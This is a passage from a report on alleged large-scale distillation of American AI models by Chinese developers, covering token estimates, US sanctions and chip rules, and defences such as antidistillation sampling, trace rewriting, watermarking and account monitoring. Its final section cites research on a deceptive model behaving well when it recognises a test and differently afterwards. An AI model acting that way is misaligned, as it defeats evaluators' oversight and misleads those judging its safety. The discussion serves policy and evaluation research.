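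These papers make a blanket denial hard to believe, at least for Alibaba. But they involve small models and thousands of examples, and their researchers published them openly. They can't confirm Anthropic's count of 28.8 million exchanges, or show that anyone trained a flagship model this way. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general, as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

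American researchers have done much the same thing. The Alpaca team trained on OpenAI's outputs and the s1 team on Google's. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says that people largely regard such work as legitimate if the resulting model doesn't compete commercially with its teacher. Developers have also distilled Chinese models. The OpenThoughts team trained its models on outputs from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and the American company Thinking Machines Lab used a Qwen model as the teacher in its on-policy experiments.

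The Commerce Ministry's claim about American use of Chinese models is partly right, although the ministry names no company. But the cases differ, because anyone can download those Chinese models without a false account. To show an equivalent case, the ministry would need evidence that an American company had secretly extracted a closed Chinese model's outputs on a similar scale. Google's report is closer to that evidence. Google said that companies and researchers around the world broke its terms, but it didn't give their nationalities.

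### How the alleged exchanges compare with known training sets

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens each. CNAS, another Washington think tank, cites his estimate in its June report *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). For comparison, the report cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek trained R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples, apart from its pretraining and reinforcement learning.

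CNAS divides Lambert's total among the three companies and concludes that each share would be orders of magnitude larger than R1's set. An equal share would actually be 8 to 21 times as large, and the shares were far from equal. The table applies Lambert's rate to each company's alleged exchanges:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Multiple of R1's 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
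| DeepSeek (February) | 150,000 | 1.4–3.8 billion | 0.2–0.6 |
| Moonshot (February) | 3.4 million | 32–85 billion | 5–13 |
| MiniMax (February) | 13 million | 122–325 billion | 19–51 |
| Alibaba (June) | 28.8 million | 270–720 billion | 42–113 |
| Moonshot (September) | 23 million | 216–575 billion | 34–90 |

The rate is a rough average and may not suit every company, but the differences are large enough to matter. American politicians mention DeepSeek most, but its alleged use of Claude would have produced fewer examples than even R1's modest set. OpenAI's separate accusation against DeepSeek may involve much more. The other companies' alleged totals would be ample for this stage of training. DeepSeek's distilled students made large gains from 800,000 examples, and s1 made useful gains from 1,000.

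These amounts are small compared with pretraining. Even 400 billion tokens would be only 4% of the roughly 10 trillion Microsoft used to pretrain Phi-4. A Chinese developer therefore still has to build its own base model, whose quality strongly affects what distillation can add.

The number of exchanges can also overstate the number of training examples. An agent that takes 50 steps to repair a program may generate 50 exchanges for a single example, so MiniMax's 13 million could represent as few as 260,000 such tasks. Much of the text would also be repeated, because the agent resends the conversation at each step. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, the student model gets only the final answer, which teaches it less than the reasoning would.

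However, token counts can understate the value of some uses, such as grading and data cleaning. A grade from a strong model may take only a few tokens, yet it can determine which of a student model's long answers to reward. CNAS gives the example of translating a whole program into another programming language while keeping every feature, where only a very capable model can judge the result. CNAS also lists data cleaning, in which an American model removes errors from material that a Chinese developer already has.

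### How much distillation explains

People's estimates of how much distillation has helped Chinese developers tend to match their side in the dispute. A US official who knew about the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

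Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, took a middle position in her Senate testimony on 22 April. She said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, and that they probably get at least some benefit. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they follow American companies so closely. She pointed out that distillation can supply training data but can't copy a whole model, and that China also has innovative researchers and other ways to obtain secrets, such as hacking and insiders. She testified before the accusations against Alibaba and over Kimi K3, which greatly raised the alleged totals.

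CNAS argues that the benefit must be substantial, because firms in such a competitive market would otherwise be making "a remarkable strategic error". This is a fair reason to think the companies expect some benefit, but it is weak evidence that the benefit is large, because the outputs are cheap. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million. CNAS puts the cost of large training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, so even a slight improvement would justify buying the outputs.

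CNAS's other evidence is suggestive. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm in an interview that distillation is widespread. Epoch AI found that distillation improved publicly available models on some benchmarks. China also has fewer companies that sell expert-written training data, so its developers may depend more on data from other models.

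According to the report, settling the question would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would be extremely expensive. The answer also can't be inferred from the models' strengths. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation would tend to produce that pattern, but so would a decision to spend limited resources on commercially useful skills.

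The history of the gap between American and Chinese models gives some reason to doubt the strongest claims about distillation. SCSP tracks the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks. By SCSP's approximate readings, the American lead shrank from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then grew to 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. The September advisory confirms campaigns only from late 2024 onward, near the end of the period in which the gap narrowed. Chinese developers may have distilled on a smaller scale before then, and much of the narrowing could have come in the last few months of that period. But the campaigns described in 2026 can't easily account for the whole change. SCSP also warns that the convergence doesn't show what caused it.

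Nvidia chips in foreign data centres were also crucial to Kimi K3's development, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. A joint British and American government evaluation found that the model's hacking abilities were still significantly below those of other frontier models.

The closest thing to a test of how much developers depend on rivals' models came in November, after OpenAI and Anthropic had made their models harder to copy. Z.ai missed its target of releasing GLM-5.5 that month, and one person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Constantin, also citing Reuters, writes that the safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work and that the company had begun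 distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

If these accounts are right, both companies had come to depend on distillation for speed. But the sources are anonymous, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters can run late for many reasons. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 that month, based on an existing model a quarter of that size. This evidence fits Toner's view that distillation helps but isn't the main cause better than it fits the advisory's claim that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. The November reports do suggest that distillation contributes more than Chinese officials admit.

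### Sanctions, chips and legislation

In the April memorandum, the US government said it would share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American companies, help them develop defences, and explore ways to hold those responsible to account. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

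*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer of open-weight models on that list over distillation. The reports of Moonshot's and Z.ai's difficulties in late November mention only chip rules and technical safeguards, not sanctions.

The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. CNAS still described it as a proposal in June, and it doesn't appear to have become law since.

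Since 19 November, the chip rule has required exporters to have a licence to supply advanced American chips to foreign data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. KIberblick puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 processors. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing power abroad. Losing that access completely could lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more, according to Reuters' sources.

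The Commerce Department's announcement, BIS (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing chip controls and doesn't mention distillation. Policy analysts disagree about how distillation and chip controls are connected. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, had criticized the April memorandum for not addressing the link between distillation and access to chips. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because large-scale extraction and training both need advanced processors. Reuters, by contrast, says distillation could weaken chip controls by letting developers achieve more with less computing power.

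Both effects are plausible, but for different kinds of training. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on 16 H100s, about one fiftieth of the new threshold, so the rule can hardly prevent distillation into a model of that size. It can slow the pretraining of a 3-trillion-parameter model, but this also gives companies a stronger reason to save computing power by training on a rival model's answers.

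### The line between legitimate and covert distillation

The administration says it does not object to distillation itself. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" intended to steal American technology is unacceptable. According to Axios, this distinction lets the government act against particular companies without restricting the open-weight models on which many American businesses rely.

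A company can clearly distil its own large model into a small one legitimately, while collecting millions of exchanges through false accounts is clearly illegitimate. But Kratsios's description combines scale, secrecy and intent, which don't always occur together. The Shanghai researchers who trained on 5,000 of o1's answers worked on a small scale and published what they did. An American startup that trained a direct competitor on a provider's outputs would break the provider's terms even if it did so openly.

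The think tanks use different criteria. SCSP is mainly concerned with whether the provider authorised the use. CNAS's definition of adversarial distillation also requires that the model be for a foreign adversary or a company under its control. An American company that used false accounts to copy Claude would therefore fall within SCSP's concern but outside CNAS's definition. A rule based on CNAS's definition would be easier to justify as national security policy, but it would also support China's complaint about a double standard.

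## Can a provider prevent or detect training on its model's outputs?

A provider can make its model's outputs less useful for training, and can sometimes show that a rival trained on them. It can't rule out copying, because answers that are good enough to help customers can usually also be used to train another model. Most defences also make the service worse for honest customers, for example by reducing accuracy or hiding the model's reasoning.

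### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

The simplest defence is to return less information. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Antidistillation Sampling* that the threat of distillation gives providers a reason to hide token probabilities and summarise reasoning traces. Hiding the probabilities limits distillers to imitating the model's text, but it also removes one way for honest customers to check how sure the model was of an answer.

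Hiding the reasoning trace matters more. Nobody seems to have measured how well it works against real distillers, but an experiment by Ren and colleagues comes close. Replacing the traces with short worked summaries, similar to what a customer gets when the provider shows only a summary, eliminated nearly all of their student model's gain in competition maths. Web agents lost much less without the teacher's reasoning. Hiding the trace therefore probably protects long chains of reasoning better than an agent's actions, which the customer has to see anyway. It doesn't stop anyone from using the model to grade a student model's answers.

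According to an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, companies typically obscure their models' full reasoning, but some users still work to extract it. Obscuring the reasoning also means that honest customers can't check it for the mistake behind a wrong answer.

### Choosing words that teach badly

Antidistillation sampling leaves the trace visible but changes how the teacher picks its words. At most points in a text, several next tokens would do. Savani and colleagues make the teacher favour those that would do a student the most harm in training. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will use, so it measures the harm on a small stand-in, the proxy:

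1. The provider computes *g*, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's parameters θ_P most increases its loss on a chosen task, such as maths problems. It saves a second copy of the proxy, moved slightly in that direction.
2. For each new token, both copies assign probabilities to every candidate. Candidates that the worsened copy finds more likely get a bonus.
3. The teacher samples from its own probabilities, adjusted by the bonus.

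In symbols, the bonus for candidate *v* and the adjusted probability are

$$\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v;\theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(v;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}, \qquad P(v) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_{\text{teacher}}(v)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where ε is a small number, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. The bonus works because of a symmetry. One training step on *v* changes the proxy's loss by an amount proportional to ⟨*g*, ∇log *p*(*v*)⟩, and Δ(*v*) approximates that same product. The provider can therefore score the whole vocabulary without trying a training step for each token.

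Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at a temperature of 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The adjusted probabilities are about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher now usually samples the second token. A token with a probability of 0.001 would stay below 0.002 even with a λΔ of +0.5, which keeps most nonsense out of the output.

The experiments used DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the proxy and the student came from different families. The team compared the method with raising the temperature, which also makes traces less useful for distillation. Raising the temperature enough to push the student below its accuracy before distillation cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. With antidistillation sampling, the teacher still scored 70% for the same effect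 on the student.

That is a much better tradeoff, but a paying customer might not accept it. Later researchers found that settings strong enough to protect the teacher often make its text unnatural or incoherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such a defence should measure the fluency and usefulness of the traces as well as the teacher's accuracy. The defence also requires more computation, because every token needs two passes through the proxy. This nearly doubles the work with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, but would add little for a very large teacher.

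The protection may not last either. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the method on small Qwen models and concluded that reinforcement learning easily undoes the protection.

### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can instead let the teacher reason normally and alter the trace before the customer sees it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrite each trace while keeping its meaning and final answer. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, they had another model propose candidates, trained several proxy students on the traces that each candidate produced, and scored each candidate by how much accuracy the students lost.

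With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell by as much as 61.3% compared with training on the original traces. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they learned the damaged reasoning more thoroughly. Neither of the two countermeasures tested, which a distiller might use, restored the students' accuracy.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriter, a much larger model, corrected its mistakes. The teacher was the same distilled 7-billion-parameter model that Savani and colleagues used. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it probably wouldn't get this gain, and a weaker rewriter might introduce errors. The company would also have to pay for a second model to process every trace.

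Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may not carry over to student models unlike their proxies, and that they mainly tested ordinary training on the teacher's text. They used the accuracy of the final answer to measure the loss to customers. But some customers read the steps to learn how to solve a problem, and a trace that is bad for training a model may also be less useful to them.

Other methods try to change less of the trace. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts, so that the rest stays coherent and the change is harder to notice. An earlier method removed the model's remarks to itself and moved conclusions ahead of the reasoning for them. Ma and colleagues say this earlier method preserved the meaning better but did little to stop distillation.

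### Finding a watermark in a student

A provider that can't prevent training on its outputs may still try to prove it happened by using a watermark, a hidden statistical bias in its model's choice of words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tests a common version, in which a secret key and the two preceding tokens determine a random "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The software adds 3 to the raw score of every green token, which multiplies its odds relative to tokens off the list by about 20. If green tokens together had a 25% chance of being chosen, they now have about 87%. The watermark has little effect where only one word fits.

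Anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count. Text written without the watermark should land on green about a quarter of the time, so among *N* tokens the number of green ones, *S*, follows a binomial distribution. The test asks how improbable the count would be by chance:

$$z = \frac{S - 0.25N}{\sqrt{N \times 0.25 \times 0.75}}$$

A *z* above 5 would happen by luck less than once in three million tries.

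A student trained on watermarked text learns a weak form of the bias. Suppose it chooses green tokens 25.5% of the time instead of the expected 25%. The excess in 100 tokens is half a token, which is too small to detect, but in 225,000 tokens it is 1,125, and *z* is about 5.5.

To test this, Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions and answers by the Self-Instruct method, and trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples. The table shows how little watermarked data was enough for detection, with the probability of so strong a result by chance:

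| What the provider knows | It can run the student itself | It can only send the student prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs the student's developer collected | 1% of the data (below 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (below 10⁻¹⁰) |
| Nothing about which outputs | 5% (below 10⁻⁵) | 10% (below 10⁻⁵) |

The bottom row is more realistic, since a distiller who uses false accounts doesn't reveal which outputs it took. The evidence is strong even there, but the test must exclude watermarked phrases that a model repeats from its prompt, because they make the model seem to have the watermark itself. When the team didn't exclude these repeats, the test wrongly flagged models that had never trained on watermarked data, with average probabilities below 10⁻³⁰. With repeats excluded, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected of a model that hadn't trained on such data.

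Ma and colleagues later compared several watermarks on GSM8K, allowing the tester only 20 questions per student. In their own method, the rewriter plants an arbitrary association in 10% of the traces. A student trained on them reveals the association when a question contains the trigger. A false alarm is a test result that flags a model that hadn't been distilled.

| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Detected in Llama 3.1 8B | Detected in Llama 3.2 3B | Detected in Qwen2.5 1.5B | Highest false-alarm rate |
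|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | – | – | – | – |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden wave in the probabilities | 69.0% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Green list | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 1% |
| Inserting a message directly | 88.8% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 2% |
| Planted association | 91.0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

The green list's failure in the Llama students is consistent with Sander and colleagues' earlier result, because they needed about 10,000 prompts when they couldn't run the student themselves. The 17.6-point loss in the teacher's accuracy is more troubling. Sander and colleagues had found that their watermark barely changed the quality of the student, but in maths a slightly less suitable token can make a calculation go wrong. Planted associations avoid this loss and need far fewer questions, but they put an odd, irrelevant statement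 in one out of ten traces that honest customers receive.

A watermark also has to be in place before the copying starts. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that a watermark's trace in a student can fade with further training. The paper also notes that a student that learns the watermark well can write text that appears to come from the teacher, which someone could use to damage the provider's reputation.

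Even a perfect test would show only that a developer trained on the provider's text, not that it broke an agreement to get it.

### Identifying a teacher without a watermark

Without a watermark, a provider can use membership inference, which tests whether a suspected student model predicts particular answers suspiciously well. Sander and colleagues found that this gives strong evidence if the provider has kept the answers it gave the suspect and can run the suspect's model. They know of no method that works when either condition fails, and both fail when the suspect used anonymous accounts and keeps its model closed.

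The alternative is to look for recognisable traits that a student model has inherited from its teacher. These can include the layout of its answers or, in DeepSeek's Llama and Qwen students, the way they decide whether to refuse. Some students also give the teacher's name as their own. A program could learn to identify which teacher's answers most resemble a model's.

Stylistic similarity is hard to interpret without knowing how similar a model would be if its developer had not collected the teacher's outputs. A watermark test has a known baseline because the key is random, so a model that never saw the watermarked text will choose green-list tokens a quarter of the time. Habits such as frequent numbered lists have no such baseline. The public web now contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing, and any model trained on the web will pick up some of its habits. A classifier trained to distinguish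 models trained on ChatGPT's outputs from models trained before 2022 might therefore flag almost every recent model. A fair test would need control models trained on the same web pages as the suspected model but not on outputs collected from the teacher, and only the suspected model's developer knows which pages it used. Resemblance can justify an investigation, but on its own it is poor evidence that a developer collected the teacher's outputs for training.

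### Watching accounts and sharing information

Providers can also look for distillation as it happens. In the September advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, and sharing information among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers that offer many companies' models through one service.

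The agencies' second recommendation is to alter the answers to requests that are malicious with high confidence, according to Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists some of the alterations: shallower reasoning, a different but correct route to the answer, or a change of style. The provider wouldn't tell the account holder, since a distiller who knew would go elsewhere.

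It is hard for a provider to be highly confident that a customer is distilling its model. The Frontier Model Forum says that every common distillation technique also has harmless uses. A teacher may want worked solutions, for example, and a software company may have a model grade thousands of answers. Because honest customers vastly outnumber distillers, even a small error rate can flag more honest accounts than fake ones. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fake, and its software catches 90% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It will flag 22,500 fake accounts and nearly 50,000 honest ones. A wrongly flagged customer can complain if their account is blocked, but may never find out if the provider silently gives them worse answers. SecureWorld points out that the advisory is public, so any heavy user can now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

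Sharing information helps because a distiller can spread its requests over several providers and resellers, so that each sees only a small part of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum by early April, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The three companies and Microsoft had founded the Forum in 2023 for safety research. The advisory calls for a wider exchange but, according to SecureWorld, doesn't specify who would run it or what legal protection participants would have. Both gaps matter because companies would be giving their competitors information about customers.

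Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence from actual use suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it can't include distillation that the company fails to notice. A cut of that size would still leave 230,000 to 2.3 million of the 23 million exchanges Anthropic linked to Moonshot. DeepSeek's student models made large gains from 800,000 examples, so being limited to 230,000 exchanges might hold a distiller back much more than being limited to 2.3 million. The reported delays at Moonshot and Z.ai in November suggest that the new safeguards have had some effect.

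### What outside researchers lose

Distillers and safety researchers both want reasoning traces because they contain information about how a model reached its answer. Safety researchers use them partly to check whether a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, warns that a deceptive model could behave well when it recognises a test and differently afterwards. It argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internal workings, because the suspicion may never appear in the trace. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends keeping models' reasoning human-readable and giving independent evaluators a standard form of access.

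These defences can make a model's reasoning harder to audit. A summary may leave out the sentence an auditor is looking for. A rewritten trace is partly another model's text, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in it has learned little about the original. Antidistillation sampling changes the reasoning itself, because the teacher continues from the altered words, so an auditor would be studying a slightly different model from the one that runs without the defence.

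Providers can exempt auditors, and the September advisory recommends informing safety researchers and outside evaluators of changes. These measures help people the provider already knows. But a doctoral student who runs thousands of similar questions through an ordinary account and asks for the reasoning each time looks much like a distiller. If the provider silently weakens the answers, the student may publish a score that is too low. In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score would make the model seem safer than it is.
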